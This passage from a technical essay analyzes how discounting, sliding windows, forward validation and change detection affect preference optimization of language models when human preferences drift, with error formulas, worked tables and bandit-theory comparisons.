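A rough calculation shows that discounting would help little at that rate. Suppose A's win probability rises steadily by 1.9 points over 100 steps, with 100 comparisons per step. Pooling would underestimate the current probability by about 1 point, and discounting with γ = 0.95 would underestimate it by about 0.4 points. But discounting would also raise the standard error from 0.5 to 0.8 points. The combined error would be about 1.1 points for pooling and 0.9 for discounting, a difference that would hardly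 ever change which response a model prefers.

Averages can hide larger changes in particular subjects. In a summary of NS-DPO for general readers, Son and colleagues give the example of asking how good language models are at solving math problems. The answer was very different in 2020 than in 2025, so comparisons that favored the 2020 answer would now be badly out of date. But this kind of drift comes from a change in the facts and affects only questions that depend on those facts.

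A developer could test whether drift matters in practice by holding out the newest comparisons from a timestamped human dataset, training on the older ones with and without a discount, and seeing which model predicts the held-out judgments better. This test needs no reward models or artificial label changes, and it is much closer to the decision a developer faces than any of the four experiments. It is not yet established whether drift in existing human datasets is large enough for NS-DPO to outperform training without a discount on this test.

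## What happens when preferences change faster or slower than assumed?

A developer who hasn't measured how fast preferences change has to guess the rate when choosing γ or w. If the guess is too fast, the model learns from too few comparisons, and if it is too slow, outdated comparisons bias the result. For a single margin that follows a random walk, it is easy to calculate how much a wrong guess increases the error. The increase is small for moderate mistakes but substantial for large ones.

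### The error formula

Let q be the variance of the margin's random move at each step, and s² the error variance of one step's comparisons. Engineers also typically assume a random walk when they analyze how adaptive filters track a changing signal, according to *Low-Complexity Variable Forgetting Factor Techniques for RLS Algorithms in Interference Rejection Applications* (2013). With a long history, discounting amounts to a running average with a constant step size of 1 − γ. At each step, γ multiplies both the old error and the latest move in the margin, and 1 − γ multiplies the new measurement's noise. The long-run mean squared error, V, must therefore satisfy

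```
V = γ² (V + q) + (1 − γ)² s²
```

and solving for V gives

```
V  =  s² (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)   +   q γ²/(1 − γ²)
           learning                tracking
```

Raising γ reduces the learning part and increases the tracking part. When drift per step is small compared with the noise, the total is lowest near 1 − γ = √(q/s²).

Near an even split, setting s² = 1 and q = 0.01 corresponds to about four comparisons per step and a log-odds margin that typically moves by 0.1 per step.

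| γ | Learning part | Tracking part | Mean squared error | Compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.003 | 0.34 | 3.5 times |
| 0.8 | 0.111 | 0.018 | 0.129 | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.095 | about 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 1.2 times |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.50 | 5.2 times |

An error of 0.095 means the estimated margin is typically off by about 0.31, or roughly 8 percentage points of win probability near an even split. At γ = 0.99 it is typically off by about 0.71, or 17 points.

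When the chosen and best values of 1 − γ are both small, choosing a value c times too large or too small makes the error about (c + 1/c)/2 times the minimum. Being off by a factor of two raises the error about 25% above the minimum, and being off by a factor of ten makes it about five times the minimum. The exact increases here are similar when the discount is too slow, but somewhat larger when it is too fast. Doubling 1 − γ raises the error by about a third, and making it ten times too large would leave only the newest measurement, with an error of 1.

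The best value of 1 − γ depends on the square root of the variance q, so a developer who misjudges q by a factor of four will be off by only a factor of two in 1 − γ.

The figures for slow discounts assume a long history. If the dataset covers only 100 steps, as in Son and colleagues' experiments, the error at γ = 0.99 is about 0.26 instead of 0.50, because there are no older comparisons to increase it. Pooling all 100 steps gives an error of 0.34.

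A window of w steps has the error

```
V  =  s²/w   +   q (w − 1)(2w − 1)/(6w)
```

The best window is about 17 steps, with an error of 0.111, which is 16% higher than with the best discount. Doubling the window to 34 steps raises the error by about a quarter, and cutting it to 8 raises it by about a third. In this case, a wrong window raises the error about as much as a discount that is wrong by the same factor.

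Both formulas give the error at the time of the newest comparisons. NS-DPO targets preferences one step later, which adds q, or 0.01, to the error regardless of γ. Each further step before people use the model adds another 0.01. After ten steps, the delay has added 0.1, which is more than the error the best discount gave at the time of the newest comparisons.

### A fixed γ when drift speeds up or slows down

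The table above varies γ for a known rate of drift. More often, a developer is already using some γ and doesn't know how fast preferences are drifting. The next table keeps γ = 0.9, the right choice when preferences move about 0.1 per step, and varies how far they actually move.

| Typical move per step | Error with γ = 0.9 | Lowest error for any γ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 5.3 |
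| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.62 | 7.0 |

The ratios are roughly symmetric, but the errors are not. If preferences change more slowly than the developer assumed, the estimate is less accurate than it could have been but more accurate than the developer expected. Its error stays between 0.053, which is the learning part, and 0.095. If preferences change faster than assumed, the error has no upper limit.

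This asymmetry favors somewhat faster discounting when the speed of change is uncertain. Because the error is linear in q, the γ that suits the average q has the lowest expected error. Suppose a developer thinks typical moves of 0.05 and 0.2 are equally likely. The average q is then about 0.021, which calls for a γ of about 0.86. A typical move of 0.1, the midpoint on a ratio scale, would call for 0.90. The argument applies only if squared error is what matters and there is enough data to support the faster discount, which is less certain for a language model than for a single margin.

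### How preference data differs from the simple case

In the formula, the noise has the same variance at every step, but yes-or-no comparisons carry less information about the margin when people mostly agree. The variance of a single comparison's measurement rises from about 4 near an even split to about 21 when one response wins 95% of the time. With four comparisons per step and moves of 0.1, this raises the best γ from about 0.90 to about 0.96. A strong preference therefore requires a slower discount, although errors in a strong margin matter less because they seldom change which response ranks higher.

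A language model also learns many preferences at once. *Reconfigurable Structures for Direct Equalisation in Mobile Receivers* (2014) derives a similar formula for a radio filter with M adjustable coefficients. In the notation used here, with D for the total drift variance per step across all coefficients, the extra error is approximately

```
M s² (1 − γ)/2   +   D / ( 2 (1 − γ) )
```

The learning part grows with the number of coefficients because each one has its own noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − γ = √( D/(M s²) ) for the best γ. If all M coefficients drift equally, D grows with M and the best γ stays the same. But if only one in a hundred drifts, the best 1 − γ is a tenth of what it would be for that coefficient alone. Son and colleagues' recommended discount factor depends on the number of features in the same way.

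In the example with q = 0.01, if only one of a hundred features is changing, the best single γ for all of them is therefore about 0.99 rather than 0.90. This γ minimizes the total error, but the changing feature's error would be about 0.50 when 0.095 was possible. A developer who tunes γ on overall accuracy could get a good average from a model that lags far behind on the one subject where opinion has moved.

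The random walk is also a simplification. If preferences move steadily in one direction or cycle, the tracking part has a different formula.

### The range of γ that worked

Son and colleagues ran their synthetic experiment with many discount factors γ and several windows. NS-DPO's reward accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ they tried from 0.5 to 0.97. Above 0.97, its results began to resemble DPO's.

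With 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps, the effective sample size is about 60 comparisons for γ = 0.5 and roughly 1,200 for γ = 0.97. Between these two settings, 1 − γ varies by a factor of 17. Under the random-walk formula, for any rate of drift, the squared error at one end of this range or the other would be at least twice the minimum.

The result is flat partly because preferences in this experiment stop changing 35 steps before the end. A fast discount therefore has almost no tracking error, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.9, and only its learning error varies. Even at γ = 0.97, comparisons from before preferences stopped changing have only about 31% of the weight. If preferences had kept changing until the last step, the slower discounts would probably have done worse.

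Another reason is that reward accuracy counts only which response scores higher, so a large increase in squared error can have little effect on it. In the random-walk example, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the squared error 3.5 times as large. If the true margin is 1, the chance of ranking the pair incorrectly rises from less than 0.1% to about 4%. If the margin is 0.3, it rises from 17% to 30%. Accuracy would therefore hardly change on a test made up mostly of clear preferences, but would fall noticeably on one made up of close calls.

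The synthetic model also has only eight parameters. Singh (2026), in *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge*, notes that the estimates of a standard recursive regression diverge when the nominal window, 1/(1 − γ) measurements, is shorter than the number of parameters. In the synthetic experiment, even γ = 0.5 gives a nominal window of two steps, or 40 comparisons, which is five times the number of parameters. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA usually involves millions of trainable parameters, so it doesn't have the same margin of safety.

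There is much less evidence on language models. In the gradual-drift test on the Helpful-Harmless data, both values of γ that Son and colleagues compared did better than DPO. Their other language model experiments don't measure how much performance suffers when preferences change faster or slower than assumed.

#### Are windows more sensitive?

Son and colleagues report that SW-DPO is more sensitive to w than NS-DPO is to γ. Training was visibly slower with a 10-step window than with a 33-step window because it used less data, but the final results were similar. Windows long enough to include conflicting labels gave worse results.

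Discounting can slow training, just as windowing can. NS-DPO needed more training steps as γ fell because only the newest comparisons then contribute much to the gradient. The decline at long windows also isn't clearly different from what happens at high γ. A 50-step window puts 30% of its weight on comparisons from before preferences settled, compared with 31% for γ = 0.97, and the window's outdated comparisons are more recent on average.

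The comparison is also hard to judge because γ and w are on different scales. In a long history, values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97 give the same effective sample sizes as windows of 3 to about 66 steps. The preprint also reports the window results as a gap in the training objective, which includes the size of the margins, whereas the 80% figure for NS-DPO is an accuracy. This difference in metrics alone could make sensitivity to w look greater.

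One advantage of discounting is that its weights decline smoothly, so moving a change point by one step never adds or removes a whole step's comparisons at full weight. But the random-walk calculation gives no reason to expect a large difference between discounting and windowing.

### Discounting when nothing has changed

Son and colleagues recommend NS-DPO even to developers who don't know whether preferences have drifted, because it "will not hurt performance" when the drift is too small to matter. They make a similar claim in the published paper's abstract, that NS-DPO does not sacrifice performance in stationary cases. If this is right, developers have little reason not to discount.

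In a test on UltraFeedback data, ArmoRM labeled every comparison, so preferences never changed. NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 matched DPO's reward accuracy.

In theory, discounting always reduces precision when preferences don't change (q = 0), because the tracking error disappears and only noise is left. Over 100 steps, γ = 0.95 gives about 2.6 times the variance of pooling. Over 1,000 steps, it gives about 26 times the variance, because the pooled sample keeps growing while the discounted sample levels off at an effective size of 39 steps. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) describes the same limit for a vehicle controller, whose estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values in a stationary environment only if the controller does not discount old data.

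This loss of accuracy probably didn't appear in the UltraFeedback run because there was so much data. With 10,000 training comparisons, γ = 0.95 left an effective sample size of about 3,900, so standard errors were about 1.6 times as large as with pooling. If 3,900 comparisons are enough to teach Llama-2 most of what it can learn about ArmoRM's ranking of these responses, discounting and pooling should be equally accurate, and the result shows only that data were plentiful. A small loss could also have gone unnoticed with only 500 test comparisons.

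Training ordinary DPO on a random 3,900 of the 10,000 comparisons would help separate these explanations. If its accuracy matched that of DPO on the full dataset, the no-drift run would provide little evidence about smaller datasets or faster discounts. Repeating that run with 1,000 comparisons, or with γ = 0.76 (the fastest discount in the Helpful-Harmless experiments), would test the claim more directly.

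### When comparisons are scarce

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and this never changes. With 100 comparisons of the pair at each of 100 steps, both pooling and discounting with γ = 0.95 would almost always identify A as the preferred response. With only one comparison per step, pooling gets it wrong about 2% of the time, and discounting with the same γ gets it wrong about 10% of the time.

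Even a large dataset can have this problem, because it may contain only a hundred comparisons about a particular subject. If those comparisons share few features with the rest, the model can't use data from other subjects to make up for the missing information. Accuracy on rare subjects could fall while the average over all subjects stays the same.

Gaps in the data make this worse. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), when new measurements carry no information, a constant forgetting factor keeps shrinking the weight of the old information, and the adaptation gain, which determines how strongly the estimate responds to the next measurement, grows without limit. The textbook gives 0.95 to 0.99 as typical forgetting factors for slowly changing systems.

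Something similar happens in the NS-DPO loss. Imagine 100 comparisons about tax questions, all 100 steps old, and one new comparison. With γ = 0.95, the old ones have a combined weight of about 0.59 and the new one has a weight of 1. A single careless judgment could therefore outweigh all the earlier ones, even if opinion about tax answers had not changed.

Small effective samples also make overfitting more likely, in which a model learns random errors in its training data. With γ = 0.95, the newest 20 of 100 steps have about 64% of the weight. A large model trained for several passes may fit individual labels in those steps, including the mistakes.

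A short window may contain only unanimous labels even when the underlying preference is not unanimous. If A beats B 80% of the time, five independent comparisons all favor A about a third of the time, while twenty do so only about 1% of the time. When every label in the window agrees, the best-fitting margin is infinite. Discounting keeps some weight on older labels, so an earlier vote for B makes the margin finite, though it can still be far too large. With five new votes for A and one vote for B from 60 steps earlier, γ = 0.95 gives a best-fitting margin of about 4.7, compared with the true value of 1.39.

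*Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* (2025) notes that least-squares estimates also become more sensitive to measurement noise when forgetting is fast or the window is short. Its algorithm combines a window with a forgetting factor, so engineers can keep the window long and adjust the forgetting factor to control how quickly the estimate adapts. Faster forgetting still reduces the effective sample, so the tradeoff between adaptation speed and noise sensitivity remains.

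#### Falling back on the reference model

When recent data provide little information, something else has to determine the model's answers. In the regression method that Singh analyzes, a penalty pulls the estimate towards an earlier one, with a different effect on each direction of the feature space:

```
share of the earlier estimate = ρ / (μ + ρ)
```

Here ρ is the strength of the penalty, and μ measures how much the data vary in a given direction. With ρ = 0.1, the earlier estimate gets 9% of the weight where μ = 1, but 91% where μ = 0.01. The new estimate therefore stays close to the earlier one in directions where the data contain little information.

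The analysis of NS-DPO includes a penalty of this general kind. Whether discounting strengthens its effect depends on whether the penalty is discounted too. In classical exponential forgetting, as described in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023), the pull towards the starting estimate fades along with the old data. Son and colleagues discount only the comparisons, so the penalty keeps its full weight. Over 100 steps with γ = 0.95, the comparisons have an average weight of about 0.2, which makes the penalty about five times as strong relative to the data as it would be under pooling.

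Stopping after a limited number of training steps can have a similar effect, even without a penalty. Comparisons with small weights produce small gradients, so on a subject with only old comparisons, the model may still be close to the reference model when training ends. A faster discount could therefore leave outdated preferences in the model's answers on such subjects, unless the developer also discounted the fine-tuning data.

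## Can the discount rate or window be set without knowing the drift?

The recommended formula for γ requires a variation budget that nobody observes, so developers need another way to choose a rate. They can test several rates on recent data, combine them, or try to detect the change itself. The choice doesn't have to be exact, because a moderately wrong value of 1 − γ adds little error. Suppose a developer tries 1 − γ = 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. If the best value lies in this range, one of the five is within a factor of 1.4 of it, and under the random-walk formula that candidate's error is at most about 6% above the minimum. It is harder to find out which of the five is closest to the best value.

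### Testing rates on the next slice of data

Forward validation trains models on data up to some date and checks how well they predict the judgments that came next:

```
choose candidate values of γ, including γ = 1 (pooling)
for each cut date c:
    for each γ:
        train on comparisons made before c, measuring their age from c
        score the model on comparisons from the next few steps
choose the γ with the best average score
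retrain with that γ on all the comparisons
```

The data has to be split by time, with the later comparisons held out. If the developer in the running example held out comparisons at random, A would win 70% of them, and the pooled estimate of 0.70 would fit them best even though only 30% of people now prefer A.

Sampling noise can hide small differences between settings. With 200 held-out comparisons and an accuracy near 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the developer scored two settings on separate sets of this size, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the developer would usually fail to detect a real advantage of 2 points.

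Scoring both models on the same comparisons reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because the comparisons on which they agree cancel out. If the models disagree on 10% of 200 comparisons, the standard error falls to √(0.10 / 200), or 2.2 points. At that rate of disagreement, a 2-point advantage would equal two standard errors with about 1,000 comparisons, while separate test sets would need about 4,200 each.

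Log loss, which DPO also uses for training, can show differences that accuracy misses. Twenty steps after the reversal, γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.9 give A win probabilities of 0.48 and 0.36, respectively. Both rank B first, so they have the same accuracy, but their expected log losses on new comparisons are 0.68 and 0.62. If both are scored on the same 200 comparisons, this gap is nearly four times its standard error. A language model's log loss also depends on how large its margins grew during training, so it would be fairer to rescale each model's margins before comparing log losses.

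Forward validation assumes that preferences will drift after the final training date much as they did around the cut dates. If the developer trained on steps 1–70 and tested on steps 71–80, before the reversal, pooling would win. A cut soon after the reversal can mislead in the other direction. With one comparison per step, the expected squared error in A's win probability is:

| Data available | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
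|---|---|---|
| 10 steps after the reversal | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 20 steps after the reversal | 0.023 | 0.015 |

A developer who trained on the first 90 steps and tested on the last 10 would therefore tend to choose γ = 0.8, although γ = 0.9 is better for the final model. Using several cut dates reduces the influence of any single one, but five rates and four cut dates require 20 training runs. A smaller model would use less compute for these runs, but its best γ may differ because it needs a different amount of data.

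### Running several rates at once

A developer can also keep several discount rates or windows in use and learn which works best. In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu do this with a method they call "bandit-over-bandit", which divides T rounds into blocks of H rounds. At the start of each block, one bandit algorithm picks a window length, and a second algorithm uses that window to make the choices within the block. The total reward from the block then raises or lowers the chance of picking the same window again.

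The length of the blocks matters because the second algorithm starts afresh in each one. Ignoring constants, the loss from these fresh starts is about √H per block, or T/√H in total. Learning which window to use costs about √(TH), because longer blocks leave fewer chances to try each window. The two costs balance at H = √T:

```
T / √H = √(T H)     →     H = √T,   total cost ≈ T^(3/4)
```

With 10,000 rounds, this gives 100 blocks of 100 rounds, so if the scheme chose among seven window lengths, it could try each about 14 times. The scheme relies on one window working well across most blocks, and no window can be longer than a block.

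Cheung and his coauthors reported regret that grows as B_T^(1/4) · T^(3/4) without knowledge of the budget B_T. The corrected bounds for linear bandits with a known budget grow at the same rate in T and B_T.

*Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) reports that the scheme works with discounts and restarts as well as windows. *Hedging the Drift* (2019), a longer version of the original paper, extends it from linear rewards to generalized linear bandits, which include logistic models.

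A fixed dataset makes one part of this easier. Bandit-over-bandit learns only how well the chosen window performed, while recorded comparisons can score every rate. Suppose the developer trains a separate model for each of K rates. After each new slice, the developer multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to every judgment that people actually made:

```
weight_k  ←  weight_k × Π p_k(recorded judgment)
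```

If the weights start out equal, the weighted average of the models' predictions has a total log loss at most ln K above that of the best of the K discount rates. With five rates, that is 1.6 over the whole dataset, whatever its size. This guarantee holds for any kind of drift, but if every rate gives a high loss, the average may too.

One model can quickly gain nearly all the weight. In the running example, the log-loss gap between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95 would make the better model's weight about 130,000 times the other's after 200 comparisons. If the slower rate later became better, its model would take a long time to regain weight. An algorithm in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, by Saha and Gupta, addresses the same problem by giving every option a small share of the total weight after each round. A developer could do this with rates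 too, but the ln K guarantee would then need adjusting.

Most developers want to release one language model, though, not five. They could release the one with the highest weight, but the guarantee for the average would no longer apply. They could also run all five and combine their answers, which takes about five times as much computation.

### Detecting a change and discarding older data

If preferences change abruptly and seldom, a developer can look for the change and drop everything before it. ADWIN, a method that Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly tries splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it discards data from the older end. For results between 0 and 1, with n₀ older and n₁ newer results, the threshold is

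```
ε = √( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln( 4(n₀ + n₁)/δ ) )
```

If the average hasn't changed, the chance of shrinking the window at any check is at most δ. A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer but raises the threshold, so the method takes longer to detect real changes.

In the running example, A's win probability falls by 0.5. With one comparison per step and δ = 0.05, the observed difference typically reaches the threshold about 24 steps after the reversal. The dataset ends after 20, so the method would probably miss the reversal. Setting δ = 0.0005 increases the delay to about 42 steps. With ten comparisons per step and δ = 0.05, about three steps are enough, because the test still needs only about 23 new comparisons. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the win probability fell by 0.1 instead, the test would need more than 700 new comparisons, even with 8,000 old ones.

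Preference datasets rarely repeat a pair, so instead of comparing labels for the same pair over time, a developer could record whether the current model predicts each new judgment correctly before training on it. A sudden fall in accuracy suggests preferences have changed, but it could also mean the new prompts are harder. If preferences reverse on a rare subject, overall accuracy may hardly change.

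Son and colleagues used a known change point to calculate γ for the Helpful-Harmless experiments. A detected change point could replace it and wouldn't have to be exact. For a true change at step 81, their formula gives γ = 0.76. If the detector placed the change at step 71, γ would be 0.84, and comparisons from before the true change would still have only about 3% of the weight. If it placed the change at step 91, γ would be 0.49, and the effective sample size would fall from about seven steps to three.

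Change detection works less well when preferences drift gradually, because there is no clear date at which to cut the data. The method may discard some data, wait for the difference to build up again and then discard more. *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* notes that, unlike windows and change detection, discounting doesn't require stored data. This advantage matters less here than in bandit problems, because anyone who retrains a model keeps the comparisons anyway.

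### Tests at several time scales

A single change detector has to compromise between detecting large changes quickly and detecting small changes at all. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) avoids this compromise with MASTER, which runs tests of many lengths. MASTER starts extra copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm at random times, some for a few rounds and others for many. Each copy uses only data from after it started, so it can find that a previously poor option has improved.

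MASTER starts shorter runs more often. In a block of 1,024 rounds, ignoring constants, it would start about eight runs of 16 rounds and two of 256. The short runs can reveal large changes soon after they happen, while the long runs collect enough data to reveal smaller ones.

The underlying algorithm must also supply an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. MASTER restarts everything if either of two things happens:

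- A run earns clearly more than earlier optimistic estimates allowed, which suggests that some option has improved.
- Rewards fall clearly short of the optimistic estimates, which suggests that the options in use have become worse.

Wei and Luo prove that this method achieves optimal dynamic regret, up to constants and logarithmic factors, without knowing the amount of drift in advance. For linear bandits with a fixed set of options, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) gives the resulting bound as B_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which is better than the corrected bounds for windows and discounts tuned with a known drift budget.

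This guarantee may mean little at realistic sizes, because the tests need large margins to avoid false alarms. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) restates the formula on which these margins depend:

```
ρ̂(t) = 6 (log₂ T + 1) · log(T/δ) · ρ(t)
```

Here ρ(t) is the underlying algorithm's average error over t rounds, which is at best about 1/√t. With a million rounds and δ = 1/T, ρ̂ is about 3.5 even for the longest possible test. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two averages can't differ by that much, and the tests could not trigger a restart. The formula gives a margin below 1 only after roughly 30 million rounds. Smaller constants might work in practice, but the proof wouldn't cover them.

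### What researchers have proved for comparisons

Dueling bandits offer the closest theory for preference data. Saha and Gupta place no condition on the preference probabilities, which don't have to follow a Bradley-Terry model or even put the options in a consistent order. Their regret bound for K options, T rounds and S switches is √(SKT), and no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. However, their algorithm must know S to achieve it. If S is unknown, their bound is S√(KT), which is √S times as large, or four times as large with 16 switches. Their bound for continuous drift also requires knowing the total amount of drift.

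*ANACONDA* removed the need to know S by using random replays like those in MASTER. It compares pairs of surviving options and drops those that clearly lose, but occasionally brings dropped options back for a while in case they have improved. Its regret grows as K√(ST), where S counts only changes in which option is best. This guarantee requires every round to have a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others with probability above one half.

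Even when the best option changes, an algorithm that keeps using the old one loses little if the two are nearly equal. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked whether an algorithm can ignore such minor changes without knowing when the major ones happen. An option's loss in a round is the probability that the best option in that round beats it, minus 1/2. With K options, one has done significantly badly over n rounds if its total loss is at least √(Kn). For example, with ten options, one that beats the current best only 40% of the time reaches this level after 1,000 rounds. A significant shift occurs once every option has done significantly badly over some stretch of rounds since the last significant shift.

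Suk and Agarwal prove that an algorithm can achieve regret of about √(KLT), where L is the unknown number of significant shifts, if preferences meet two conditions in every round. The options must have an order, which may change from round to round, and whenever i ranks above j and j above k,

```
strong stochastic transitivity:   δ(i, k) ≥ max( δ(i, j), δ(j, k) )
stochastic triangle inequality:   δ(i, k) ≤ δ(i, j) + δ(j, k)
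```

The first condition requires i to beat k at least as clearly as i beats j and as j beats k. The second limits how much more clearly i can beat k. A general guarantee requires both conditions, because if preferences can violate either one, there are cases with three options and no significant shifts in which every algorithm loses at least T/8 in expectation.

Their example for the second condition shows why. In one state, option 1 barely beats 2, 2 barely beats 3, and 1 always beats 3. In the other state, all three results are reversed. A fair coin picks the state in each round, so every comparison comes out 50–50 on average and the data can't show which option is which. Option 2 is safe because it never loses by much, while options 1 and 3 are each certain to lose to the other half the time. An algorithm that always played option 2 would do well here but badly if options 1 and 2 swapped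 roles.

Preferences that change at random in every round are an extreme case, so the result doesn't show that ordinary drift is impossible to track. The Bradley-Terry model also meets both conditions. If i leads j by 0.85 and j leads k by the same amount, δ is about 0.20 for each of these pairs and 0.35 for i against k, which is more than 0.20 and less than the sum of the two, 0.40.

Pooled judgments from different people may not meet these conditions. Suppose again that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B always beats C, but A, which ranks first, beats C only 60% of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity fails. A Borda ranking is another possible target, but it is harder to learn when preferences change. Saha and Gupta's bound for it grows as T^(5/6) for a fixed number of switches, so halving the average loss takes 64 times as many rounds. *Non-Stationary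 Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) notes that this bound also requires knowing the drift, and gives a better one.

### What carries over to language model training

A bandit algorithm selects its next comparison and gets the result immediately. If a rejected option may have improved, the algorithm can test it again. A developer with a fixed dataset can't do this, so the replays in MASTER and ANACONDA have no direct equivalent.

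The dataset allows forward validation and offline versions of the ensemble and the change detector. Each requires repeated training, because a model can't be tested fairly on judgments it has already trained on, but all three can use the same runs. Training with five discount rates and four cut dates produces 20 models. Their scores can be used for forward validation, their predictions to update an ensemble's weights, and their errors to check whether accuracy fell suddenly.

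A developer who can still collect data can run the repeated-judgment test that Chen and colleagues suggest on a random sample of old pairs, which is the closest equivalent of a replay. Because raters are inconsistent, the developer should also repeat some recent pairs and check whether judgments of the old pairs flip more often.

Methods that adapt the discount during preference optimization still seem rare. Recent work on related problems mostly concerns choosing among existing models or responses. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which routes each request to one of several language models, discounts old results geometrically. It recommends calibrating the forgetting rate and the amount of exploration together, because they jointly determine how aggressively the router tries alternatives.

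*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses prediction errors to trigger forgetting. The system picks one of several responses for a user, predicts the user's rating and keeps a running average of its errors for that user. When a new error exceeds the average, the system becomes less certain about similar responses and is more likely to try them again. In tests on PRISM, with 1,500 users, 21 language models and simulated drift, it scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods with sliding windows or discounts. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating.

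The trigger is very sensitive because the latest error makes up 70% of the running average. A single odd rating can look like a change of taste, and the system increases its uncertainty after about 40% of interactions. A false alarm does little harm here because the next few ratings can correct it. In NS-DPO, lowering γ after a false alarm would discard useful comparisons, and a developer with a fixed dataset would have no new ratings to correct the mistake.

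## What happens when the change is steady, cyclical or partial?

Forward validation can find the best single γ, but even that γ can fit badly when preferences keep moving in one direction, return with the seasons or change on only a few subjects. In each case, the old comparisons contain useful information that weighting by age alone can't extract.

### A steady trend

Suppose the margin between two responses rises by v at every step. A discounted average then describes preferences as they were γ/(1 − γ) steps ago, which is the average age of its data. The estimate is therefore always too low by the same amount:

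```
lag = v · γ / (1 − γ)
```

With γ = 0.95, the weighted average age of the comparisons is 19 steps, so if the margin rises by 0.02 per step, the estimate is always 0.38 too low. With about four comparisons per step near an even split, γ ≈ 0.89 best balances lag and noise, with a mean squared error of about 0.084 and a lag of 0.16.

The remedy is to estimate the slope as well as the current level:

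```
margin at a given age = current level − slope × age
```

In a log-linear model, learning a trend takes a second parameter for every feature, to represent how fast its effect on preferences is changing. tDPO, which writes the time step into the prompt, could in principle learn a trend too, but it did no better than DPO in its one test. If the trend is a straight line, a line fitted to all 100 steps has no lag. Its mean squared error at the newest step is about 0.04, half that of the best discount.

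Fitting a line is risky because the trend may stop. Suppose the margin rises by 0.02 per step for 80 steps, then stays at 1.60 for the last 20. The fitted line puts the current margin at 1.85, which is 0.25 too high, while discounting with γ = 0.89 gives an estimate only 0.02 too low. If the developer extends the line to a release 50 steps later, the error grows to about 1.1.

Fitting the line to discounted data is a compromise. With γ = 0.95, the line overshoots by about 0.12 in this example, but its variance is about 2.6 times that of a plain discounted average with the same γ.

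Another option is to let the trend flatten. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) did this in a study of Netflix customers' movie ratings. Koren modeled each customer's gradual drift as proportional to the time from that customer's average rating date, raised to the power 0.4, so doubling the time increases the drift by only 32%. He generally did not try to forecast changes in taste, which he called "seemingly too difficult" with so little data per customer.

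### Cycles

People might prefer short answers on working days and longer ones at weekends. Pooling many weeks of comparisons gives the average preference, so it misses the cycle. A discounted estimate moves with the cycle, but its swings are smaller and later than the true ones. A short delay does little harm when the cycle is long, but when the cycle is short, the estimate can be above average just when the true preference is below it, which is worse than using the average.

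Discounting can predict worse than pooling when preferences are cyclical. For example, a developer might use γ = 0.7 to predict the next step of a margin that repeats the values 1, 0, −1, 0. When the next margin is 1, the two most recent margins were 0 and −1, and the discounted estimate is −0.14. Pooling gives 0, which is closer. Over the whole cycle, the root-mean-square error from discounting is 16% larger than the error from pooling.

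For a smooth cycle of any length, with ω = 2π divided by the number of steps in the cycle, the comparison is

```
error of discounting / error of pooling  =  |1 − e^(−iω)| / |1 − γ e^(−iω)|
```

The complex number e^(−iω) represents a delay of one step. The numerator measures how far the preference moves in one step, relative to the cycle's amplitude, and the denominator comes from adding up the discounted past. Discounting does worse than pooling when the ratio is above 1, which happens whenever cos ω is less than (1 + γ)/2. For γ = 0.95, this covers every cycle shorter than about 28 steps, and for γ = 0.7, every cycle shorter than about 11.

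| Steps in the cycle | Ratio with γ = 0.95 | Ratio with γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 52 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The ratios don't include sampling noise, which discounting also increases. When cycles are short, discounting with γ = 0.95 is at most 2.6% worse than pooling, because the estimate hardly moves within a cycle. The extra noise usually does more harm. For a yearly cycle with weekly steps, γ = 0.95 removes only 6% of the error. γ = 0.7 removes 62%, but leaves an effective sample of less than six weeks.

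A better remedy is to give each part of the cycle its own term, such as one for each season or day of the week. Comparisons from last December then help to estimate preferences for next December, despite the eleven months of other data between them. However, each term has less data, and a developer needs data from several cycles to tell a cycle from a trend. Even a plausible cycle may not be worth modelling. Koren describes periodic terms for both movies and customers, but left them out of the reported results because he found no periodic effects in the Netflix data that significantly improved predictions.

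### When only some preferences change

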